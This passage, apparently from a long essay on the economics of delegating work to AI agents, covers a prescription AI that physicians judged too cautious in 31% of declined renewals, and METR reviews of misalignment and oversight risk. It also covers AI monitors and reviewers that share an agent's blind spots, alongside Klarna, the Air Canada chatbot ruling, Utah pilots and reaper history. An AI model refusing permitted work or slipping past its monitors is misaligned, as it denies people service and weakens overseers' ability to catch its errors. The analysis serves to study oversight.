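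The third decision, Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in February, went the other way. As summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, the company argued that the world could end up less safe if one company stopped while its rivals raced ahead. This could be true if the company that stops is more careful than those that take its place. But any company could make the same argument, including the least careful one, and it becomes more persuasive to each of them as the others speed up.

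### How long the limits might last

Companies have kept deliberate limits despite competition, but so far the limits have been short or fairly cheap. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, moved most of Astra's idle capacity to other models and released Astra less than a month after the August 7 finding. The monitoring is a continuing expense, but OpenAI can apparently afford it. This doesn't show whether the company would withhold a model for a year while a rival sold a similar one.

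In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. The clause does not oblige OpenAI to relax anything, and in August 2026 the company accepted restrictions that its main rival, Anthropic, did not. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to slow down because its own safeguards were strong enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

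Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. A company that cannot show its model is safe has to choose between waiting indefinitely and accepting weaker evidence, and the pressure to stop waiting grows each month if rivals keep releasing models.

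A shared rule would reduce that pressure, since no company would fall behind by following it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a joint letter asking governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. Companies that want such rules may be trying to hold back their rivals, or they may sincerely prefer to go slower but be unwilling to do so alone. In the second case, a limit that no company would keep by itself could last if all of them had to follow it.

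Research agents also make oversight harder within each company. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that automated researchers could produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review, while giving companies a reason to employ fewer researchers who could review them. They add that even a company able to oversee its agents may choose not to because of the cost. AI monitors could make up for some of this, and people freed from routine work could spend more time on oversight, though they could also spend it on making models more capable.

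At present, agents' own limitations may be preventing more harm than companies' safeguards. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but redacted nothing.

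If they are right, an agent's unreliability is both an economic limit and an accidental safety measure. Companies will try to remove it because it costs them money, and as it disappears, safety will depend more on the deliberate limits.

That may happen soon, and it may be hard to see from outside. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR based this on much greater access to Anthropic's data than it had for the October review. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it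 could help other AI developers move faster.

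## Mistakes that reach the public: customer service, prescriptions and insurance

How much public-facing work a company delegates to AI agents depends partly on how much of the harm from their mistakes falls on the company itself. OpenAI loses the chip time when one of its own agents wastes an experiment, but a customer-service bot's mistake harms the customer first, and the company bears a loss only if the customer complains, sues or leaves.

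### Klarna's AI assistant

In early 2024, the Swedish "buy now, pay later" company Klarna launched an AI assistant worldwide, using OpenAI's technology. According to the company's announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also said that customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, that they were as satisfied as with a person, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

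These figures are hard to reconcile. To handle 2.3 million chats in a month, 700 people would each need to finish about 156 per working day, which would take almost 29 hours at 11 minutes per chat. Either staff had been handling three or four chats at once, or the assistant's chats were much simpler than theirs, in which case the comparison of speeds overstates the assistant's advantage.

Klarna had cut its workforce from about 5,000 to 3,500 by mid-2024, largely by not replacing people who left, according to *Klarna AI Customer Service*, a case study by the software vendor Perspective AI. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had cut too much and was hiring people for premium support again. He said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service.

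Klarna did not return to its old system, though. On a call about the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reported. AI answers the easy questions and people serve VIP customers, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna has also tested on-demand staffing, recruiting workers from among its customers. Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, still described a mix of AI and people in June. In November, Klarna gave a small group of users an assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

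Klarna's experience suggests that quality limits service bots more than cost does. If the first month's volume had continued all year, the expected $40 million would have been about $1.45 per chat. Klarna started hiring people again while the assistant was still saving it money, so cheaper tokens would not have changed the decision. The limit is still economic, because if the assistant handled harder cases well, Klarna would presumably give it those too. Some customers may want a person however good the AI is, but offering them one is a way to earn money rather than to prevent harm.

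Prices per resolved conversation would be a better guide to the cost of service bots than Klarna's own estimates. Some vendors charge only when the bot resolves a conversation, so they bear the cost of failed attempts. But these prices can hide poor quality, because a conversation can look successful when the customer leaves satisfied with a wrong answer.

### The Air Canada ruling

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page it linked to said the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading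 words".

Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

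Business Law Today notes that the decision is not a court ruling, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, points out that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The reasoning would still apply to an AI agent, because Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The award was about US$600 at the time. At the $1.45 saved per chat in the Klarna estimate, each such award would cancel the savings from about 400 chats. An unchecked bot would therefore still save money unless more than about one chat in 400 led to a successful claim, and very few do. The danger is that a bot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while an employee who misremembers the policy misleads only the customers they serve. If 10,000 travellers had relied on the answer Moffatt received and each had recovered the same damages,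 the airline would have owed C$6.5 million.

The ruling also leaves companies two ways to avoid paying. Moffatt won by proving negligence, so a company that takes reasonable care might owe nothing for the errors that still occur. Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument about its contract terms because the airline had not supplied the relevant text, so a company that does supply it might succeed.

### How liability prices an error, and when it fails

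Liability raises L, the cost of an uncaught error in the delegation sum, by making the company compensate the people it harms. If each harmed person has a chance π of winning compensation A, the company's expected payment for each of them is:

π · A

A company has the right incentive to prevent an error only if the compensation it expects to pay equals the harm. If each award just covers the harm, every harmed customer must claim and win. Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline for months, filed a claim without a lawyer and received the money 15 months after the flights. Many people would have given up. If one in 20 persisted and won, an error that cost each customer C$650.88 would cost the airline about C$33 per customer. Courts could correct for this by awarding 20 times the loss, but ordinary compensation covers only the loss itself.

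The table compares four invented errors, each of which does $1 million of harm in total.

| Error | People harmed | Loss per person | Chance of compensation | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 2 | $500,000 | 80% | $800,000 |
| Wrong advice about a refund | 2,000 | $500 | 5% | $50,000 |
| Drug that works less well than an alternative | 1,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Small overcharge | 200,000 | $5 | 0.01% | $100 |

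Suppose a check costing $100,000 would prevent any one of these errors. It would be worth paying for in all four cases if the company counted everyone's losses, but it would save the company money only in the first. The overcharge is too small for anyone to pursue, and patients on the weaker drug may never find out that they could have felt better. Even if they did, they would struggle to prove that the AI was the cause. These are the errors most likely to fit the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that unchecked deployment will be profitable for companies while society bears the risk.

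Other pressures reduce the gap. A regulator can fine a company for the overcharge, lawyers can combine thousands of small claims into one case, and bad publicity can cost far more than compensation. But all of these depend on somebody noticing the error.

### Insurance

A company that insures against its agents' mistakes replaces a small chance of a very large loss with a regular premium. If the insurer can see whether the company checks its agents' work, it can charge less to a company that does, and checking may still pay for itself. Otherwise, a company that stops checking saves money while the insurer pays for the extra errors. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of each loss or by requiring particular precautions.

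Insurers have begun to treat AI errors as a separate risk. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla started offering cover for losses when an AI system performs badly, through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business whose policy includes such an exclusion might have to buy separate cover or bear the loss itself.

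Losing insurance should make a company more careful if it can pay for its mistakes, but may have little effect on one that can't. Suppose a start-up worth $2 million uses an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up can lose at most $2 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. It would refuse to spend $100,000 a year on a check that removed the risk entirely. If the law required it to insure the full $50 million, the premium would be at least $500,000 a year, and the check would be a bargain as long as the insurer lowered the premium in return.

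In medicine, a contract can specify in advance who insures an AI's decisions. A Utah programme that lets AI renew prescriptions includes malpractice cover for those decisions, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. But the article warns that the law on responsibility is unsettled and advises health-care providers to check their own exposure to liability.

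### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah tests medical AI under temporary agreements that relax some state rules for a named company. The state aims to collect evidence for 12 months before changing its laws permanently, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system serves only adults, does not treat severe acne and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. Supervision loosens in three stages:

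1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The first stage can show whether that figure is roughly right, but it cannot rule out rare, serious errors. If physicians found no dangerous prescription among 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, as in the second stage, that upper limit would be about 0.6%. An error that harms one patient in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of appearing among those 500. This uncertainty is more acceptable for acne creams than for heart drugs, because most mistakes with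 acne creams would do little harm.

Sampling in the third stage is better at finding repeated faults than individual mistakes. A physician who reviewed 10% of prescriptions would miss nine out of ten isolated errors. If the same fault affected 22 patients, the physician would have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, but by then most of those patients would already have the wrong treatment.

An older pilot shows that a program can move slowly through its planned stages. Doctronic has used AI since early 2026 to renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 common drugs. Patients must already be stable on the drug, and the pilot excludes drugs that need regular lab tests, Medical Economics (2026) reported. The company planned to have physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous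 AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But Tanner (2026) noted in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorizing every request on November 4.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the first physician to review those cases agreed 91% of the time. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it did not approve, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. These results come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. The disagreements between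 physicians also make it hard to say what counts as an error.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill needs a new clinical assessment, and warned that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. These patients would be unlikely to sue, so liability gives a company little reason to prevent this harm. In April, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

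### Loosening on evidence and loosening to save money

Both companies have a financial reason to end the reviews early. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives Nolla's starting price as $4.99 a month, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5. At that rate, Doctronic loses money on every renewal a physician checks, and reviewing a Nolla patient's first prescription uses up the first month's fee.

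A company that only wanted to save money might drop the physician review if physicians became more expensive, even if the AI had not improved. Unlike such a company, Utah can also consider harm to patients that never leads to a claim. Rules on the number of pilots in a cockpit rest on similar reasoning. Like the approvals in the Singapore Consensus, the review is a deliberate limit for now but resembles an economic one in the long run, because Utah plans to relax it as evidence accumulates.

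Klarna instead cut staff first and found out afterwards which customers still needed a person. That is a reasonable way to learn when a mistake usually means a frustrating chat, but a poor one when it could mean a dangerous prescription.

Someone must also decide how much evidence is enough to loosen the limits. According to Tanner, Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told a summit in New York that nobody yet knows whether 95% accuracy, or even 80%, is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. Published descriptions of Nolla's stages give numbers of patients, which measure experience rather than safety. Without an agreed error rate, the state could let a mediocre system advance because it had treated enough people, or hold back a good one indefinitely.

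A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would instead give a state 90 days to decide on an AI provider's application, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. An understaffed regulator could therefore end up removing the limit without looking at any evidence.

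### Who pays when medical AI is wrong

Utah relaxed its licensing rules for Nolla but left liability in place. The state's agreement with the company (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The Air Canada ruling did not rule out such disclaimers. Injured patients can still sue under any law the agreement does not waive.

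Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law, published on November 24, that covers AI systems that act before a clinician reviews their decisions. Anyone who controls such a system could face a malpractice claim as if they were a health-care provider, including the developer and anyone able to configure the system or switch it off. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, so if a start-up couldn't pay, the patient could collect from a wealthy hospital that also controlled the system. The hospital would then have a reason to ask what checks the start-up runs.

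Under the same draft, checking a sample of prescriptions, or reviewing one after it reaches the patient, does not count as "meaningful review". Review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time does not count either, so a company could not avoid the stricter rules by hiring one physician to approve thousands of prescriptions a day.

Under the draft, the law would presume that a clinician who relied on wrong AI output met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Hospitals and developers would not get this protection, which makes sense because they choose the system and can see its failures across many patients.

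Juries may push clinicians towards agreeing with the AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, the share rose to 72.9%, but it was 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who expects the harsher verdict has a reason to accept the AI's recommendation even when it looks wrong, and will catch fewer of its mistakes by doing so.

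## What adoption economics predicts when a machine gets cheaper

Uber's caps, Klarna's staffing and Utah's physician reviews all reflect agents' current costs and failure rates. Economists have studied how decisions about using a machine change as it improves or gets cheaper, and one of their standard cases is a machine for cutting wheat.

### The reaper

Obed Hussey patented a horse-drawn reaper in the United States in 1833, and Cyrus McCormick patented his a year later. Few farmers bought one until the mid-1850s. In 1966 the economic historian Paul David argued that for most of those 20 years, a typical farm was too small for a reaper to save money. The machine cost the same whether it cut ten acres or 100, so a farmer needed enough grain to spread the cost over. A machine's adoption threshold is the scale, wage or price at which it becomes cheaper than the work it replaces. For the reaper,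 the threshold was the acreage of grain at which buying one saved money.

Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out David's formula. A farmer breaks even when the wages saved in a year equal the yearly cost of owning the machine:

S · m · w = (δ + 0.5r) · C

Here S is the acreage of grain, m is the number of days of labour the reaper saves per acre, and w is the daily wage. C is the reaper's price, δ is the share of that price lost each year to wear, and r is the interest rate. Interest applies to only half the price because, averaged over the machine's life, about half the money is still tied up in it. Solving for S gives the threshold:

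S = (δ + 0.5r) · C / (m · w)

In an invented example, a $120 reaper lasts ten years and the interest rate is 6%, so owning it costs $15.60 a year. The reaper saves 0.4 days of labour per acre, at a wage of $1 a day.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 39 acres |
| Wages rise by a quarter | 31 acres |
| The reaper's price falls by a quarter | 29 acres |
| The reaper lasts five years and interest is 10% | 75 acres |

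According to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a paper on reaper sales in the eastern states, David put the threshold for adopting a reaper at about 46 acres at the start of the 1850s, 21 acres more than the average farm had in wheat. A few years later, the gap was only five acres. Guinnane and Wright (2023), in *Paul A. David*, a memoir of David's work, attribute the narrowing to more cleared land, cheaper reapers, and higher harvest wages during the Crimean War boom.

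Adoption can jump suddenly even when the threshold farm size for buying a reaper falls steadily. Suppose farm sizes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten acres. When the threshold is 21 acres above the average, fewer than 2% of farms are large enough for a reaper. When it is five acres above, 31% are. If agents have a similar threshold, prices might fall for several years with little effect on adoption before another cut increases it sharply.

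The shape of the distribution of farm sizes also affects which cause looks most important. David compared the threshold with the average farm and concluded that wages and machine prices mattered most. Pomfret used the full range of farm sizes in Ontario, where farmers adopted the reaper about a decade later, and found that better machines mattered most, followed by larger farms, and then wages and machine prices.

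### Farmers who shared

David's formula assumes that each farmer buys a reaper alone and uses it only on their own farm. *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (Olmstead, 1975) found that, in a random sample from the McCormick company's sales ledgers, 24% of reapers in 1854 and 23% in 1859 were bought jointly. Other owners cut their neighbours' grain for a fee. An 1849 advertisement claimed that many buyers had earned back the price of the machine this way in a single year.

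Olmstead concluded that the threshold should apply to all the grain a machine cuts, whoever owns the land (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). Two neighbours with 20 acres each who shared a reaper would just pass the 39-acre threshold in the example. Sharing was limited because everyone's grain ripened at about the same time and one reaper could cut only around 110 acres in a season.

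Olmstead also thought David had underestimated the cost of owning a reaper. A committee in Illinois assumed that reapers lasted only five years, and in 1860 one manufacturer charged $135 in cash or $145 in three instalments, an implied interest rate of 29%. In a later note, *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, Olmstead (1979) calculated that correcting two of David's figures raised the threshold by about 93%. A threshold that high makes the boom of the 1850s hard to explain unless farmers shared reapers.

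Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found that a surprisingly large number of the reaper's early buyers had small farms, and argued that local markets for reaping had helped the machine spread. The threshold idea survives in a weaker form, since Guinnane and Wright point out that in the 1860 census, farms with more land still had clearly more machinery. But some of the causation may run the other way, because a farmer who owns a reaper has a reason to sow more wheat.

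AI models are shared much more widely than any reaper was. A company that pays by the token can run an agent once, for a few cents, without buying a chip. But it can't share the work of connecting the agent to its own files, writing instructions for its procedures and finding out where the agent goes wrong. This work takes about as much effort for ten tasks as for 10,000, so there is still a threshold number of tasks below which an agent isn't worth setting up.

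### Computer vision in 2024

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated such thresholds for computer vision, an earlier kind of AI that recognizes things in images. To find which tasks US businesses could profitably automate, they surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a system would need to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate, including data, engineering and compute, and compared it with the wages employers paid for that part of the job.

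One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating those checks perfectly would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of a custom vision system. If the system cost $100,000 a year, a bakery would need about 35 bakers to break even. David calculated the break-even point in the same way, using acres instead of bakers.

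Svanberg and colleagues found that, across the economy, only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks were for work then worth automating. They projected that if costs halved every year, machines would be cheaper than people for half of vision tasks by 2026, but people would still be cheaper for some in 2042. They also found that automation would spread faster if specialist companies sold vision as a service to many firms, much as a farmer could hire out a reaper to neighbours.

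The estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they assume that someone has to build a separate system for each task. Current general-purpose models can inspect a photograph of flour without special training, which removes much of the fixed cost. The bakery would still have to decide whether to trust the model's answer, whereas Svanberg and colleagues treated accuracy as something a firm could specify and buy.

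### Why adoption lags behind profitability

A machine can take decades to spread even after it has passed its threshold on paper, often because using it requires other things that its price does not include. Olmstead, in *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture*, points out that a farmer needed horses as well as a reaper to replace workers. By the end of the war, the loyal states had 21% fewer horses and mules than they would have had if earlier growth had continued. Farmers also tended to buy machines after good harvests, when they had cash, whether or not that was when the machines saved them most.

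In Britain, farmers often had to drain and rearrange their fields before a reaper could work in them. Many were tenants, so the landlord would share the benefit of any improvement. Guinnane and Wright report David's finding that, before 1875, the whole investment would not have repaid a loan at 3.5% interest. They describe the same pattern in American factories. The main electric power inventions date from the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after companies built single-storey factories laid out around the flow of materials.

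In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross studied how AT&T replaced its telephone operators, who connected calls by hand and once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took until the late 1970s to finish.

Feigenbaum and Gross found that the manual switchboard was tied to nearly every other part of the business. AT&T could not just replace operators with machines, because its equipment, procedures and customers' habits had developed around operators. It had to adapt the business and the machines to each other before automation could start. Even then, switching machines were at first profitable only in larger markets, and they spread to smaller ones as they improved or became cheaper. AT&T therefore faced both a profitability threshold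 and an organizational delay, and a cheaper machine would have shortened only part of the wait.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. The history of the telephone supports their argument. OpenAI's research staff are a counterexample, as their median token use rose about 40-fold in under five months. However, those researchers could reorganize their own work and worked near the agents' developers, advantages that a hospital or an insurance company doesn't have.

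A lag in adoption can look like caution. Suppose a bank still has employees approve every payment five years after agents could have done it safely. It may be protecting its customers, or it may just not have rewritten its procedures yet. Unrewritten procedures are an economic limit, even if agents are already cheap and reliable enough, because the bank would rewrite them once that was worth the effort, without any change in its values.

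Old and new methods can also coexist for a long time. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* describes a long stage in which farms kept both horses and tractors, largely because early tractors could not do every job. They damaged crops planted in rows, so no price cut could have made them a full replacement for horses on corn farms. Agents that handle routine cases while people do the rest may be at a similar stage.

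### Checking as a cost of its own

The reaper formula has no term for checking the machine's work, because a farmer can see at a glance whether a reaper has cut the wheat. This is a serious omission when the machine is an AI agent.

Catalini and colleagues build their theory on this difference. They model two costs: the cost to automate a task, which falls as compute gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, and the cost to verify the result, which depends on human time and experience. If the first falls quickly and the second hardly moves, agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. The two costs divide tasks into four zones:

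| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues suggest that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they can check these in seconds. Cheaper compute moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top. Unless checking also becomes cheaper, tasks in the right column move into the Runaway Risk Zone.

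Catalini and colleagues also expect people who can check agents' work to become scarcer. Experts learn by doing routine work early in their careers, and agents are taking over that work. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced tasks, while employment was stable or growing where it mainly assisted people. Experienced staff may add to the shortage by recording what they know as training data, which helps automate their own jobs.

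A shortage of checkers is dangerous if companies use agents for hard-to-check work instead of leaving it undone. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to do this, because the company keeps the gains while other people bear much of the harm. They call this the "Trojan Horse" externality. The agent's output satisfies every measure the company tracks but isn't what people wanted, so the harm builds up unnoticed.

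In the earlier example, an error does $20,000 of damage, of which the company bears only $2,000. By the delegation sum, the company stops checking when the failure rate falls to about 4%, but checking remains worthwhile for society until the rate falls to about a third of one percent. If failure rates halved every year, the company would stop about three and a half years too early.

In that example, the problem eventually disappears because the agent becomes so reliable that nobody would pay for the check. Catalini and colleagues expect the opposite, since agents will take on longer tasks with higher stakes. If each error did $200,000 of damage and the company still bore only $2,000 of it, the company would stop checking about seven years too early. The outcome depends on whether reliability improves faster than the stakes rise. Total harm also depends on the number of runs, which tends to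 rise as tokens get cheaper.

### When the worker decides how much to check

In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers choose how much to delegate and how much to check, and the harm from too little checking falls on the employer instead of on strangers. More effort spent checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and some workers are better at spotting errors than others. The worker has to put in the effort, while the employer has more to lose from a mistake.

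The table uses the model's default values for a worker of medium speed. The AI costs nothing to run and is right 65% of the time. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| Best choice for the worker | Tasks done correctly | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: do everything by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| With AI, poor at spotting errors: delegate without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
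| With AI, good at spotting errors: delegate and check | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Both workers gain from the AI, but the employer gains only from the worker who can check its output. The worker who is poor at spotting errors skips checking because it takes more effort than it returns, not out of laziness or overconfidence.

A more accurate AI can lower the employer's payoff. When the AI is right 57% of the time, a worker who checks poorly still does the work by hand. At 58%, that worker slightly prefers to delegate everything, and the employer's payoff drops from 6.8 to 3.1. The payoff does not fully recover until the AI is right about 72% of the time.

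Runs in this example are already free, so expensive compute cannot be the cause. The model requires only that the person who pays for the check has less at stake than the person harmed by an error. Unlike the theory of Catalini and colleagues, it does not require checking to become scarcer over time. An employer can try to correct this mismatch in stakes by training people to spot errors or by changing what it rewards, although Huang and colleagues warn that changes to incentives can backfire. Strangers harmed by a company's agent usually have no such influence over the company.

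### Does checking have to stay expensive?

One premise of the theory is that human time keeps the cost of checking high. This is already wrong for work that a computer can check, such as proofs and well-tested software. In Anthropic's tester study, an automated check also blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Checking can get cheaper as compute does for narrow questions, such as whether a proof is valid or a command is destructive.

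Someone still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove, or that the tests cover what customers need. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Easier checks would probably widen that gap, because developers can most easily train and test agents on work that a computer can score.

Catalini and colleagues argue that having one AI model review another's open-ended work creates false confidence. This is the obvious way to make checking cheaper, but they say the agent and the reviewer share the same assumptions, so the reviewer is likely to miss the agent's mistakes.

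If a fifth of an agent's errors come from a blind spot it shares with its reviewer, and the reviewer catches 95% of the rest, the reviewer catches 76% of all errors. Adding a second copy of the reviewer raises the total to just under 80%, and more copies can't raise it past 80%, however cheap they are. A company that tested its reviewer only on errors outside the blind spot would believe the reviewer caught 95% of all errors.

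This is a good argument against assuming that two models' errors are independent, but it does not show that AI reviewers are worse than people. Human reviewers also share blind spots, and they get tired. Companies can measure the overlap, for example by having experts recheck a random sample of the work the reviewer approved. They can also reduce it by using a different kind of check. A proof checker applies fixed rules and did not learn from the same text as the agent, so it is unlikely to share the agent's misconceptions.

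Catalini and colleagues do not think checking has to remain a bottleneck. They propose tools that condense an agent's behaviour into something an expert can review quickly, and simulated practice to train new experts. They also want agents that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight is weak, which would reduce the damage from errors rather than make them easier to find.

### Cheaper runs, cheaper checks and cheaper errors

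"Cheaper agents" can mean several things, and each affects delegation differently. The table starts from the earlier example of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. A run costs $12, a check that catches 90% of failures costs $60, and doing the job by hand costs $400. Each cell gives the cheapest way to do the job and its expected cost.

| Change | Uncaught error costs $2,000 | Uncaught error costs $20,000 |
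|---|---|---|
| None | Checked, $184 | By hand, $400 |
| Runs become free | Checked, $172 | By hand, $400 |
| Checks become free | Checked, $124 | By hand, $400 |
| Checks catch 99% of failures | Checked, $155 | Checked, $191 |
| Errors cost a quarter as much | Unchecked, $112 | Checked, $244 |

Making AI agents cheaper to run should lead companies to delegate more of the tasks that were already almost worth delegating, with the same human checks as before. If price were the main limit, companies would hand over new kinds of work soon after each price cut. If they mostly delegate more of the same work and then complain that they have too few reviewers, the limit is how much work people can check.

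Cheaper checks should make checking more common, because companies would restore checks they had dropped as too expensive. But for dangerous tasks, a check's price may matter less than its quality. In the right-hand column, even a free check leaves delegation at $484, more than the cost of working by hand, because the check still misses one failure in ten. At the original price, a check that missed only one in 100 would cut the cost of delegation to $191. A cheap AI reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the agent would therefore do little to make these tasks worth delegating.

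Reducing the cost of errors has the most direct effect on whether anyone checks. In the left-hand column, the company drops the check once an uncaught error costs it less than about $730. Backups, spending limits and an undo button can reduce the loss that far by preventing most of the damage. A contract that makes the customer bear the loss has the same effect on the company's decision, but the damage still happens.

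## Looms that stopped when a thread broke

In the 1890s, American cotton mills began buying looms that stopped when a thread broke, which made errors easier to find and less damaging. The looms also changed their own bobbins. With these two features, one weaver could look after two or three times as many looms, although neither feature kept threads from breaking.

### Why a power loom needed watching

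Cloth is woven from lengthwise warp threads, about 1,800 in a piece a yard wide, and a weft thread that a shuttle carries back and forth between them. The plain power loom, the standard machine in 19th-century mills, did this without help but kept weaving when a warp thread broke. As Sandberg (1974) explains in *Lancashire in Decline*, the weaver had to notice the break quickly, stop the loom and repair the thread before the flaw grew.

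An American loom of about 1900 ran at roughly 190 picks a minute. At 50 picks to the inch, it made almost four inches of cloth a minute, so a broken thread that nobody noticed for ten minutes would leave a flaw more than a yard long. According to the National Park Service, which has working looms at Lowell, Massachusetts, mills had to sell such cloth far more cheaply, if they could sell it at all.

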